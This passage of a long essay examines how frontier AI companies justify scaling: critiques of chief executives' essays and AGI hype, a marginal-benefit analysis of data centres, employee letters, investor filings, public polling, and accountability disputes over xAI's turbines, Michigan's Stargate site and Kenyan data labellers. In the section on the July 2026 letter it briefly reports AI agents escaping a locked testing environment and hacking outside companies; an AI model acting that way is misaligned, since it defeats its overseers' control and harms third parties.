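Most readers are more likely to come across an essay by a chief executive than to see these premises set out in order. In *The Compulsory Imaginary*, Barkett (2026) closely read two such essays from autumn 2024, Altman's *The Intelligence Age* and Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*. Altman's is about a thousand words long and, in Barkett's view, has the tone of a prophet, while Amodei's is about ten thousand and has the tone of a scientist. But Barkett argued that both construct the same "sociotechnical imaginary", Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim's term for a shared public vision of a desirable future that science and technology will supposedly bring about. He found four rhetorical moves in both essays.

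Self-exemption occurs when a writer rejects the role of prophet and then adopts it. Amodei wrote that he was put off by AI leaders who talk as if they were "a prophet leading their people to salvation", then forecast a doubled human lifespan and a lasting victory for liberal democracy.

Teleological naturalisation means presenting the result of business decisions as the next stage of history. Altman, for example, traced history from the Stone Age through the Agricultural and Industrial Ages, and wrote that the path to the Intelligence Age is "paved with compute, energy, and human will".

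In a qualified acknowledgement, a writer admits a problem but immediately makes it part of the hopeful story. Altman, for example, raised the worry about lost jobs, but wrote that he had "no fear that we'll run out of things to do" and compared threatened jobs to lamplighting, which nobody now wishes to do.

Implicit indispensability makes a company seem necessary without presenting it as a business. Amodei's essay names Anthropic only twice and does not discuss its revenue or competitors, but it describes a future that people could hardly reach without companies like it.

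In the argument for scaling, naturalisation supports the claim that AGI is coming anyway, and indispensability supports the claim that it matters who builds it. OpenAI used such language in its 2025 infrastructure paper, which repeated Altman's line about compute, energy and human will in a policy case for building more of everything that produces computing power. A few lines later, OpenAI wrote that free societies build infrastructure "because people want or need it", which is hard to reconcile with the idea that history has already laid the path.

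Barkett's evidence is too thin for his conclusions. He studied two texts and reports no check by another reader, who might have classified the passages differently. His own classifications are inconsistent. He treats Altman's brief warning about "extremely high-stakes challenges" as self-exemption, although it fits his description of qualified acknowledgement at least as well. To show that Amodei believes history has a destination, he quotes a sentence that begins "If not inevitably, then at least as a statistical tendency", but that sentence is about democracy and doesn't call anything inevitable. Amodei's later remark about an inevitable rite of passage would have been better evidence.

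A more serious problem is that an essay supports Barkett's thesis whether or not it admits risk. If a chief executive ignores the dangers of AI, the essay counts as utopian, and if he discusses them, the discussion counts as a qualified acknowledgement. Barkett saw part of this difficulty and proposed a test. An admission is more than a rhetorical move if it narrows the claims that follow, introduces real alternatives or is maintained through the rest of the essay.

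The test is good, but Barkett applies it harshly. Amodei listed five factors that limit what intelligence can achieve, including the slowness of the physical world and the need for data. Barkett calls this "a real analytical effort", then discounts the list because it makes the optimistic forecasts look calculated. But the limits can be real even if listing them has that effect.

Barkett also had no example of a comparable company that avoided the four moves. He considers the absence informative, since no other firm is in quite the same position, but it also means nothing in his study could have counted against his argument. He says he examined how the essays work, not whether they persuade anyone.

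Amodei's essay of September 2026 comes close to being the missing case. It opens with the familiar benefits, but he recommends slowing down because of the risks. By Barkett's own test, this admission of risk affects the argument, so the head of a frontier developer does not have to stop at qualified acknowledgement. Indispensability has held up better. Karpf mainly asked of the same essay who should set the pace, and whether anyone should let the industry regulate itself.

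### AGI as a goal that ends discussion

In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) used the term "deep hype" for promises to transform civilisation at no fixed date, which are almost impossible to verify now. Ordinary hype, by contrast, gathers around a new product and fades when the product disappoints. Nine kinds of uncertainty sustain deep hype. Four concern what AGI means, what people would use it for, when it will arrive and what it will be worth. The other five concern its effects on governance, the economy, relations between states, human survival and ethics. Promoters can therefore present AGI as close enough to require investment now, yet distant enough that they need not show results.

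Part of this account is out of date. Belsunces Gonçalves called AGI a fiction on the grounds that it is "not technically feasible", but OpenAI now has more than a billion active users, and Anthropic reports that AI systems increasingly help to build their successors. Many forecasts of capability also come with dates. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, in 2011 gave even odds of AGI by 2028, and people will soon know whether he was right. The term "deep hype" fits these forecasts less well than it fits the promise that AGI will benefit everyone, for which the Charter gives neither a date nor a measure.

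The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the large AI companies, wrote in 2025 that AGI had become "the argument to end all other arguments". It argued that the goal is so abstract and absolute that it takes priority over every other goal by default. One of its examples is Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, who dismissed AI's harm to the climate on the grounds that humans are not set up to coordinate a solution to climate change. On this reasoning, AGI has the best chance of solving the problem, so the harm from data centres becomes a reason to build more of them. Promoters of AGI can also leave it to the AGI to discover how a solution would work, which people who promised technical fixes in the past had to explain themselves.

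The institute compared this with the Strategic Computing Initiative of the 1980s, on which the Reagan administration spent a billion dollars seeking broad advances in AI, and which failed even by its own standards. The comparison is a fair warning about paying for scale based on a promise, but it is weak evidence about today's systems. The institute also cited a survey from early 2025 in which 76% of nearly 500 AI researchers doubted that scaling up current methods would produce AGI, but this is weak evidence about today's systems too. By September 2026, Amodei was writing that AI had been advancing "drastically fast" since roughly the summer.

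AI Now's critique also shares a weakness with Barkett's. AI Now argues that enthusiasm and warnings of extinction both help the industry because both make AI look powerful. That may be true, but an argument that helps a company can still be sound. To refute Schmidt, a critic would have to show that the data centres are unlikely to make up for their emissions, or that some other measure would do more for the climate.

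Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, looked at what the single goal does to research. They described six traps that talk of AGI makes worse:

- People use the word as if they agreed on its meaning.
- Vague goals lead to experiments whose claims nobody can refute.
- Technical language hides political and ethical choices.
- Money, circumstance or luck selects the goal in place of merit.
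- The promise of a general system postpones decisions about what it is for.
- Most communities and many academic disciplines have no part in choosing the goal.

The disagreement over meaning damages the argument for scaling most directly, because the argument needs "AGI" to mean the same thing throughout. The promise of benefit describes AGI as something that cures diseases and spreads prosperity. The Charter defines it by economically valuable work. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) noted that this definition assumes other kinds of work are worth less. The later paper also cites a press report that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed on another definition, under which OpenAI achieves AGI only when its systems can generate at least $100 billion in profits. A company could make that much without curing diseases or spreading prosperity, so evidence that scaling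 leads to AGI in the commercial sense does not yet show that it leads to the AGI that would benefit everyone.

Blili-Hamelin and Graziul's group want researchers to set specific goals, pursue many at once and involve more people in choosing them. They doubt that a better definition of AGI would be enough, though they accept that some attempts at one are thoughtful, because people who adopt AGI as a goal usually want a single vision for the whole field, which conflicts with having many goals. The group also expect the words "general" and "intelligence" to attract utopian hopes and apocalyptic fears however carefully anyone defines them.

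If the field must have one overall goal, they propose "the support and benefit of human beings", which is close to what OpenAI and Google DeepMind already profess. But they would pursue it differently, by gathering evidence that a technology meets people's needs and giving those people a right to question decisions and dissent. On this view, a company can have a good mission and still be the wrong body to certify that its next data centre serves that mission.

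### The total benefit and the benefit of one site

Even an accurate estimate of AGI's benefit can mislead people who use it to judge a single decision.

If AGI were worth $100 a year to each of 8 billion people, its total benefit would be $800 billion a year. If a new data centre cost each of its 50,000 neighbours $5,000, for example through noise or lower property values, their losses would total $250 million. One year's benefit would be 3,200 times as large, a comparison that makes the neighbours' complaint look almost frivolous.

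But one data centre does not produce AGI and may only make it arrive a little sooner. Suppose this site has a 10% chance of bringing the benefit forward by one day. A day's benefit is $800 billion divided by 365, or about $2.19 billion, so the expected gain is about $219 million. AGI is worth as much as before, but the neighbours now lose about $31 million more than everyone else can expect to gain.

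The site's benefit is the difference between a world with the site and a world without it, which economists call the marginal benefit. The total benefit of AGI is the wrong figure because nobody was choosing between AGI and no AGI. Whether even a larger marginal benefit would entitle a company to override the neighbours' refusal is a separate moral question.

The result depends heavily on the guesses. With a 12% chance of saving a day, the site's expected benefit is slightly more than the neighbours lose. With a 10% chance of saving a week, it is about $1.5 billion, or six times what they lose. The example doesn't establish whether the benefits of real data centres exceed their neighbours' losses. To argue that they do, a company would have to defend its estimates of how likely the site is to make a difference and how big that difference would be.

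A developer might object that AGI could require a hundred sites, none of which achieves much alone. In that case it makes sense to judge all hundred together, and their combined benefit may be very large. But the developer must then weigh that benefit against the costs of all hundred sites, not just one. At the same rate, their 5 million neighbours would lose $25 billion.

If AGI is coming anyway, each company's contribution is smaller still. If a rival would have built it a few days later, a company can take credit only for those days and for whatever it did better. The more certain AGI is to arrive, the less any one company's data centres add to what humanity gains, so the claim of inevitability weakens the promise of an enormous benefit as a reason to build them. Likewise, if OpenAI could build elsewhere, the Pike County campus is worth only its advantage over the next-best site.

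Amodei wants to slow down so that work on preventing risks can keep up with capabilities. If he is right, bringing AGI forward by a day could do more harm than good, even without counting the neighbours' losses.

Friar wrote that OpenAI chooses its investments by looking at evidence such as growth in users, commitments from businesses, revenue and how fully it uses its existing capacity. The company aims for "the right capacity, at the right time, against credible demand" and does not claim to add up humanity's benefit. The measures she listed are sensible ways to judge what one more site would add for customers and investors, but none of them estimates how much sooner humanity would benefit or what people living next to the site would lose.

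## Whether employees, investors and the public accept the story

A mission statement can make a decision seem legitimate only to people who believe it, and the text alone can't show whether they do. Barkett's study of two chief executives' essays left that question open. For a frontier developer, acceptance matters most among those who could stop it: employees who could leave, investors who could withhold their money, and governments. The public has less direct power, although the companies say they work for its benefit.

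### Employees who joined for the mission

In April 2025, former OpenAI employees went to federal court to oppose the company's plan to end its nonprofit's control of the business. According to China Daily (2025), they said the nonprofit structure had helped OpenAI recruit and that the mission had inspired many employees to join. Jan Leike, who had resigned over the company's security practices, said of the plan, "Not what I signed up for when I joined OpenAI", according to The Decoder.

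These critics were trying to persuade people, and high pay and interesting problems would attract researchers to a laboratory without any mission. Still, the critics treated the mission as part of the bargain they had made when they took the job, and they complained when they thought OpenAI was breaking it, which suggests they saw the mission as more than a slogan.

People who believe in the mission but lose faith in one company may start another. Several former employees told Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, that Anthropic's seven founders left OpenAI largely because they felt its leaders did not take safety seriously enough. Most of Anthropic's early staff came from the AI safety community, and Leike joined later. By November 2026 the company had more than 5,000 employees. Belief in the mission had thus created another competitor, which gave other developers one more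 reason to scale.

Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, drew the opposite conclusion and quit in September 2026 over safety concerns. On November 19, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Coxon joined more than 100 protesters outside its San Francisco headquarters. They demanded a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build still more powerful AI on their own. A resignation is better evidence of conviction than a statement because it means giving up a job, but Coxon's doesn't show what the thousands who stayed believe. Former employees and others close to the company told Nolan that it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew.

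### The July 2026 letter

Two months before resigning, Coxon had signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter from employees of frontier developers. The signers warned that once AI automates AI research, capabilities could grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them. They said each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration" (text reproduced in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development, so that it could be slowed if necessary. The Decoder pointed out that they did not call for a pause.

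*Pacing the Frontier*, a copy saved by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), lists 1,134 signers on July 28, the day the letter came out. Anthropic employed 533 of them, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. Nearly a quarter signed anonymously. Willison (2026) reported 1,324 signers by early August. The letter can't be used to infer what a typical employee thinks, because people chose whether to sign and Anthropic's 533 signers would be about a tenth of its November workforce.

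Senior leaders also signed the letter, so it was not a revolt against management. They included Amodei, Anthropic's chief scientist Kaplan, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki, and Nicholas Joseph, who leads the training of the base models behind Claude. OpenAI endorsed the letter as a company, and began its endorsement with "the core of our mission", which it described as working out how to ensure that increasingly powerful AI benefits everyone.

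It is harder to say whether belief in the mission produced this demand for restraint. It apparently did for a few of the seventy signers who left public comments. Jason Bohrer, a safety researcher at Meta, wrote that AI could "benefit all of humanity" but that safety had to advance at the same pace as capabilities. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI recalled the company's position that democratic processes, not individual laboratories, should decide the pace of progress, and added, "I strongly agree." Wolfe was holding OpenAI to its own words, much as Lyotard's scientists could use the story of emancipation against a government that professed it.

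But only about half a dozen of the 70 comments mention benefits for everyone. Far more begin with danger or competition. Max Kaufmann of Anthropic was "quite scared of the pace of progress", and an anonymous Google employee worried about having children who would not live full lives. People can have these fears without believing in a corporate mission. Recent events also gave employees reason for alarm. A week before the letter, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). One Meta engineer cited that breakout as a reason for signing.

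The mission therefore seems to have given some employees a reason for restraint and others a respectable way to express a fear they already had. It did not commit any of them to stop building. A signer could support a future slowdown and keep training larger models in the meantime, because the letter's premise is that no company can slow down alone.

None of the 70 commenters mentions people who live near data centres. The employees asked for restraint on humanity's behalf, and an international agreement on the pace of AI could satisfy all the employees without giving the people of Pike County a say.

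### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic filed for its share sale on October 26, 2026. On the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company tells buyers that it is a public benefit corporation. Such a company is for-profit but must by law balance its stockholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of those its conduct materially affects. Anthropic's purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly, for humanity's "long-term benefit". The prospectus also warns that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan reported.

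Investors have reason to read these sentences differently from employees. On a prospectus cover, the mission serves partly as a warning that directors may sometimes put other interests ahead of stockholders' returns. The sentence about existential risk also has a legal use, because a company is harder to sue for hiding a danger it has disclosed. Neither sentence is evidence that anyone bought shares to benefit humanity.

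In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) concluded that Anthropic wanted to "claim Big Mission" while sounding as ordinary as it could. In his reading, the company mentioned existential risk only briefly, treated the problem of making AI pursue the right goals as fairly ordinary, and played down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety. Mowshowitz takes the risk of human extinction very seriously, so a document written by securities lawyers was likely to seem too calm to him. Its tone may reflect the conventions of prospectuses more than a change in the company's views.

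His reading of the business plan matters more. According to Mowshowitz, the plan centers on "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, and Anthropic told investors that it would lose to its rivals without this. He also understood the company to be saying that it would not pace the frontier by itself. He put its computing commitments at roughly $800 billion.

So Anthropic asked investors to finance the process that its chief executive, three months earlier, had asked governments to help control. The two positions are compatible if slowing down alone would put any developer at too great a disadvantage. The prospectus presents benefit to humanity as the company's purpose, but the reason for speed that Mowshowitz found there was competition from rivals.

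Anthropic's share price is poor evidence that investors believe in its mission. The company was worth about $1.76 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, but within ten days its value had fallen closer to $1 trillion. Its stated purpose had not changed, so something else moved the price. Some investors may value the company's safety culture, which its president, Daniela Amodei, stressed at the Nasdaq on the morning of the listing, but they could do so for commercial reasons, because cautious businesses may prefer a supplier they trust.

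### What the public expects

Anthropic has also compared the public's expectations with those of its own employees. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of responding staff and 39% of US adults expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. This was one of eight tasks, the easiest of which was writing a routine email. For each task, respondents estimated when AI could match a skilled expert, whether or not anyone would actually use it that way.

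*2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary of the study, explains that the two groups answered under different conditions. In August, the polling firm Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 adults from an online panel that anyone can join and weighted their answers to match the population. Anthropic polled its own staff, received 1,334 responses and did not weight them. Adults could answer "don't know", which 12–21% did depending on the question, and the researchers left those answers out. Staff could skip questions but had no "don't know" option. When Morning Consult repeated the public survey in September, the 39% figure had risen to 44%.

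These differences are too small to explain a gap of 52 percentage points, so employees do expect far more from AI than the public does. But both surveys measured expectations, not consent. Someone who expects AI to make great discoveries may still want nobody to build it. There is a hint of this in the same study, where people in both groups who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment.

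### Hope for the benefits, distrust of the companies

Other polls are closer to measuring acceptance. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five American surveys that had recruited respondents at random, which makes them more reliable than panels open to anyone. All five found more negative views of AI than positive ones. In June 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 adults how the increased use of AI in daily life made them feel. It found that 52% were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% felt both equally. The ratio of mainly concerned to mainly excited respondents was more than five to one, up from about two to one in 2021, when Pew used slightly different wording.

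Anthropic (2026) commissioned the most useful survey for judging the mission. YouGov questioned 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over from its online panel in November and December 2025. Asked to pick their top three from a list of 17 hopes for AI, 48% included curing diseases such as cancer or Alzheimer's, more than chose any other hope. Amodei promises this benefit more often than any other.

Only 15% of the same people trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution in the survey. The federal government and international bodies each got 20%, and independent experts got 43%. When Anthropic asked how to ensure that AI develops in humanity's interest, 47% put legal liability for harm among their top three answers, and 44% chose putting safety ahead of growth. Fewer chose independent watchdogs with real power (29%) or slowing AI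 development for safety (27%).

In terms of Lyotard's four features, many Americans share the hope for the promised future but reject the authority that companies claim now on the basis of it. A company cannot assume that someone who wants a cure for cancer has also agreed to let it decide how fast to build AGI. Slowing down was not the most popular remedy. Respondents apparently cared more about who would pay for the damage, but the question allowed only three choices, so it can't show how many would support a slowdown if asked directly.

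The promise that AI will set people free has less support than the promise of cures. In a May 2026 poll of American adults reported in *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026), 36% chose the statement that AI would help people find greater purpose "by freeing human beings from most routine tasks". The other 64% chose the statement that AI would undermine purpose by replacing people in most tasks. The wording may have widened the gap, because only the hopeful statement was limited to routine tasks. Even so, the poll comes close to directly testing whether people believe the story of emancipation, and most respondents did not.

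Opinion is also divided about the prosperity AI might bring. *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports an index of public feeling about AI, based on more than 7,300 adults, that stood at 42 out of 100 in October 2026. People expected AI to make the economy grow but not to create jobs. A household can therefore believe Altman's forecast of abundance and still doubt that it will benefit.

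In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, called for a ban on superintelligence until there was "strong public buy-in" and a scientific consensus that it would be safe. More than 50,000 people signed the statement, according to the Center for AI Safety. The signers did not say how much support would count as strong, or whether a national majority could agree on behalf of people who would bear unusual burdens.

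For *What 81,000 people want from AI*, Anthropic had an AI system interview Claude users in 159 countries. One American freelancer credited Claude with leading to a correct diagnosis after nine years of wrong ones. An American technical support specialist had lost a job because the employer wanted to use AI instead. These are little narratives in Lyotard's sense. Anthropic collected them because it thought public debate lacked a vision of AI going well that was "grounded in the concrete aspirations of people around the world". But it invited only its own users, which excluded people who live beside a data centre and have never used Claude, and it decides what to do with the answers.

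### Governments and national advantage

Governments can interpret the same promise as being about their own country. In 2023 the British government defended light regulation of AI by saying it would bring "stronger economic growth, better jobs, and bold new discoveries that radically improve people's lives", as quoted in ITPro's *Tech pioneers call for six-month pause of "out-of-control" AI development*. The last phrase resembles the claim about benefit to humanity, but the statement puts growth and jobs first, and British ministers answer to British voters for both.

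American officials have reacted more visibly to AI's capabilities than to companies' stated purposes for it. In April 2026 Anthropic revealed that its unreleased Claude Mythos model had found security flaws in widely used software that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. According to Axios, this jolted the Trump administration into acting as the industry's gatekeeper for the first time. The government moved to control releases, but did not accept that the company had a right to decide.

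The companies appeal to officials' concern about rival countries. OpenAI's 2025 policy paper compared American and Chinese reactor construction, and in a statement on openly available models in the summer of 2026, Amodei warned of authoritarian governments building AI "more powerful than those built by the US". The employees' letter instead asked Washington to support an international effort. One signer from OpenAI saw an arms race with China as the greatest threat, while another from Google was encouraged by China's stated interest in working together on safety. Rivalry can thus be used to argue for speed or for a treaty, and an official can accept either argument without believing that AGI will benefit everyone.

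### Whether the mission or the results persuade people

A sceptic could explain much of this without any grand narrative. On this view, the companies win the support they need because of revenue, benchmark scores and competition with China, and the mission plays no real part. Legitimation would then depend on performativity alone.

That explanation fits the evidence from investors and governments fairly well, but not the evidence from employees. OpenAI's former staff would have had little reason to go to court over the mission if it were only decoration.

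Anthropic's dispute with the US military offers a partial test, because principle and performance conflicted. Anthropic refused to let its technology be used for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon designated the company a "supply chain risk". TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that nearly a thousand employees of those two companies then urged their own employers to resist similar pressure. A company that cared only about results would probably have been less willing to risk its government business.

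But a refusal can bring a company admirers and recruits, and OpenAI and Google, which also profess to benefit humanity, were reportedly negotiating to take up the arrangement that Anthropic had rejected. A developer could also oppose mass surveillance without any theory about humanity's future. The episode is better evidence that some values outweigh revenue than that the story about AGI outweighs it.

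Performativity, the idea that good results make a technology look legitimate, does not easily explain public opinion. In Anthropic's survey, 75% of respondents thought AI was at least as good as people at research. Yet even for the tasks at which they rated AI highest, nearly half wanted no AI involvement in their own work. Rainie and Anderson found that 65% of American adults had used a large language model in the past week, up from 52% in early 2025. Concern rose in Pew's surveys as AI improved and more people used it, whereas performativity implies that it should have fallen.

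Most Americans do not trust AI companies with these decisions, despite the mission and the results, and the companies have kept scaling. People may use AI because their employer expects it or because everyone else does, and put up with a data centre because they see no way to stop it. Going along with a decision for these reasons does not mean accepting it as legitimate.

An experiment could help separate the two explanations. Researchers would show randomly chosen people the same plan for a data centre. Half would read that the owner is building AGI to benefit all of humanity. A separately chosen half would read that the owner has fast-growing revenue and leads the benchmarks, so some people would read both messages, some only one and some neither. Everyone would then say whether the company has the right to build if local residents object. That question matters because someone might like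 AI and still answer no.

Suppose 30% say yes after reading neither message. If 31% say yes after reading the mission alone, 45% after the results alone and 46% after both, the mission has little effect. If the mission alone raises the figure to 45%, it has a substantial effect even without the results. If the figures are instead 31% for the mission alone, 40% for the results alone and 60% for both, the mission adds one point for a company without strong results and 20 points for a company that has them. That pattern would support the idea that the two kinds of legitimation depend on each other.

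Researchers would need other tests for employees and investors. They could offer job seekers similar jobs with and without a mission and measure how much pay people would give up for the mission. They might infer investors' beliefs from how a company's share price moves when it delays a profitable model for safety reasons and nothing else changes that day. Comparing whole companies would be less reliable. For example, SpaceXAI makes the weakest claim to benefit everyone, but Musk's reputation could affect its hiring more than its mission does.

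The data centre experiment should also include people who live near a proposed site, because almost everyone in a national sample would be judging the plan from too far away to hear its turbines.

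## What accountability to particular people looks like in practice

People who live near a proposed data centre can speak at a zoning hearing, try to remove the officials who approve the project, or go to court. Data workers and authors have also brought claims against frontier developers. Their cases can show how far those companies answer to the people who bear the burdens of AI, and whether the companies defend themselves by appealing to humanity's benefit.

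### Who has to answer to whom

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the public administration scholar Mark Bovens complained that the word "accountability" had become "a dustbin filled with good intentions". He defined it more narrowly as a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum can be a court, a parliament or even a single journalist. The consequences range from a fine to a ruined reputation, and someone other than the forum may impose them, as when parliament acts on a failing that an ombudsman has exposed.

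Local accountability here means a duty to answer to identifiable people affected by a decision, who can question it and impose consequences. This definition excludes much of what companies offer their neighbours. Transparency and consultation are not enough on their own, because a company can publish a report that nobody in particular has the power to question, or ask residents for their views before a decision without owing them a justification afterwards. OpenAI's promised annual reports on Pike County would count only if somebody there could challenge them and act on the answers.

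Bovens's definition doesn't specify who is entitled to act as the forum. Grant and Keohane (2005) compared two answers in *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics*. In the delegation model, powerful people answer to those who entrusted them with power, and in the participation model, to those their actions affect. The two can conflict, as they do at the World Bank, which answers to the governments that fund it but says it wants to be more responsive to the poor people its policies affect. National elections avoid the conflict because voters both grant power and live with the results.

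Companies have no equivalent of an election. Grant and Keohane pointed out that multinational firms gained their power without authorisation from anyone who represents the world's population. A frontier developer's shareholders can hold its directors to account for how they use the shareholders' money, but the shareholders had no authority over a neighbour's air or an author's book, so they could not delegate that authority to the company.

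OpenAI's Charter describes a duty to humanity, but Grant and Keohane argued that there is no global public to answer to. No legal institution gives the world's people the authority to act together, and few of them communicate across borders about policy. Grant and Keohane also doubted that being affected by a decision is always enough to earn a say in it, because then everyone who buys petrol could join OPEC's deliberations. A company that answers to all of humanity therefore has no forum in which to do so, whereas a township has a board that holds scheduled meetings in a hall.

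The practical questions in each of the following cases are who is harmed, where they can bring a complaint, what answer the company owes them, and what happens if that answer is not good enough.

### xAI's turbines in Southaven

xAI's Colossus 2 data centre, which runs its chatbot Grok, is in South Memphis, Tennessee. Many of the people who live with its exhaust are in another state, because the gas turbines that power it stand in Southaven, Mississippi. In *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities*, Earthjustice, an environmental law group, says the plant is half a mile from homes and a mile from an elementary school.

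The NAACP, a civil rights organisation with members living near the plant, sued xAI in April 2026, with Earthjustice representing it. *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (Stan, 2026) reports the NAACP's allegation that xAI and a subsidiary installed turbines between August and December 2025 without air permits. By April the plant had at least 27 turbines, with a combined capacity of at least 495 megawatts. According to the complaint, they could emit roughly 1,700 tons a year of nitrogen oxides, which help to form smog. Earthjustice says they could also emit up to 19 tons of formaldehyde, which can cause cancer. These figures are potential emissions, not measurements.

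The neighbours can go to court because the federal Clean Air Act lets private citizens sue polluters. The NAACP wants the court to shut down the unpermitted turbines, require the best available pollution controls and impose penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation, or about $45 million for a violation that lasts a year.

xAI replied that it had permission. In July 2025 Mississippi's environmental regulator told the company that its turbines needed no permits. The regulator considered them mobile because each sat on a trailer, and temporary because each would stay for less than 12 months. xAI also questioned the neighbours' right to a forum. It argued that the NAACP could not sue on its members' behalf, and that the law allowing citizen suits was unconstitutional because only the executive branch may enforce federal law, according to Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with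 Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026).

The executive branch did not want to enforce it. In June the Justice Department asked to intervene and have the case dismissed, claiming that the NAACP "threatens American national, economic, and energy security", as the Mississippi Free Press reported. The court denied the request on October 19. Within days, the department filed a claim against the NAACP, seeking a declaration that the department could end the suit, according to *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI* (Moltzen, 2026).

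On October 30 Judge Debra M. Brown allowed the case to continue. She accepted that the regulator had "fairly notified" xAI of its view, but ruled that this view did not bind the court and that the plant is not a mobile source under federal rules. She also upheld citizens' right to sue, because they act "on their own behalf, in their own name".

The ruling was a victory for the neighbours, but it did not order xAI to stop or pay anything. If the NAACP's dates are correct, it came almost 15 months after the first turbines began running. By then the plant had grown. Earthjustice, in *NAACP Asks Court for Emergency Action to Stop Illegal Air Pollution*, accuses xAI of adding turbines after the NAACP complained, and the plaintiffs' lawyers put the total at 59. Residents have separately filed a class action over constant noise and vibration, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's xAI Gets Trump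 DOJ Backing*.

### Saline Township and the Stargate site

The people of Saline Township, a farming community of 2,277 in southeastern Michigan, had an elected board that could refuse a data centre before it was built. On September 10, 2025, the board voted 4–1 against rezoning 575 acres of farmland for a project by the developer Related Digital. The treasurer, Jennifer Zink, said the project conflicted with the township's master plan and the township's emergency services were not ready.

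Related Digital and the landowners sued two days later. They accused the township of exclusionary zoning, or unreasonably keeping out a legitimate use of land, which they argued Michigan's constitution forbids. According to Planet Detroit (2025), a local news outlet, the accusation had some merit because the township had no industrial areas. Lawyers warned that the developer might also seek damages, and cited a $50 million judgment against another Michigan community.

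By early October the board had agreed to settle. Its attorney, Fred Lucas, called the agreement "the lesser of two evils" and said that nobody should take the vote as support for the data centre (WEMU, *Saline Township approves consent agreement for rejected data center*, 2025). The board settled before any judge had decided whether its refusal was lawful, because it could not afford to continue the case.

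In return, Related Digital promised the township $8 million for fire services, $4 million to preserve farmland and $2 million for community projects in the consent judgment, a settlement with the force of a court order. It also agreed to limit noise to 55 decibels, not to use water for cooling, and to repair neighbours' wells if its operations dried them up. These terms make the company somewhat accountable to residents for how the site operates, but not for the decision to build it.

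On October 30, 15 days after the judgment was filed, Related Digital (2025) announced with Oracle and OpenAI that the campus would be part of Stargate, OpenAI's programme of very large data centres. Related Digital is developing the campus for Oracle, whose customer is OpenAI, so OpenAI never had to justify it to the board that had refused it. Altman later joined Oracle executives in trying to win over sceptics and called the site a "huge bet" on AI (Planet Detroit, 2026), but by then the sceptics could not stop the campus.

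Some residents also wanted a referendum. Lucas explained that voters can overturn a board's decision to rezone land, but this board had refused to rezone and then settled a lawsuit through a consent judgment, which voters cannot overturn (The Sun Times News, 2025). In January 2026 the board did rezone the land, as the court had ordered, but it restored the agricultural zoning two weeks later. According to ClickOnDetroit's *Saline Township residents frustrated after zoning vote blocks referendum* (2026), this angered residents because it left them with no rezoning to vote on, while the developer could keep building under the judgment.

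Kathryn Haushalter, who lives 256 yards from the site, asked the court to throw out the settlement, which her lawyer said the parties had "negotiated and signed in secret". She argued that the board had never voted in public on the final wording. The judge turned her down, according to The Sun Times News (2026).

The settlement also obliged the township to approve a 12-year, 50% tax break. The parties valued the project at $4.8 billion when they signed the settlement, but by July 2026 the valuation was $43 billion. After hearing nearly two hours of objections, the board approved the tax break only for the original $4.8 billion. Gardner (2026), in *Massive data center wins local tax break*, estimated that this limit reduced the tax break's value from $147 million a year to less than $20 million.

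The limit lasted three days. The board voted 5–0 to remove it after the township's attorney warned that it violated the settlement, Planet Detroit reported. One year of the full tax break is worth more than ten times the $14 million Related Digital had promised for fire services, farmland and community projects. Oracle still expected the project to generate over $150 million a year in taxes, far more than farmland would. In August, Haushalter asked the State Tax Commission to reject the tax break, arguing that the township had skipped required steps, according to WNOV's *In bid to stop Saline Data Center tax break* (2026).

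### Data workers in Kenya

Frontier developers also depend on outsourced workers who label data. In late 2021 OpenAI hired Sama, an outsourcing company, whose staff in Nairobi read and labelled passages describing child sexual abuse, murder and torture so that a filter could learn to detect such material. Perrigo (2023), in the TIME investigation *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, found that OpenAI's contracts set a rate of $12.50 an hour and that the workers took home between $1.32 and $2, or 11–16% of that rate. Sama replied that the rate also covered its overheads, and that workers could earn as much as $3.74 an hour after tax.

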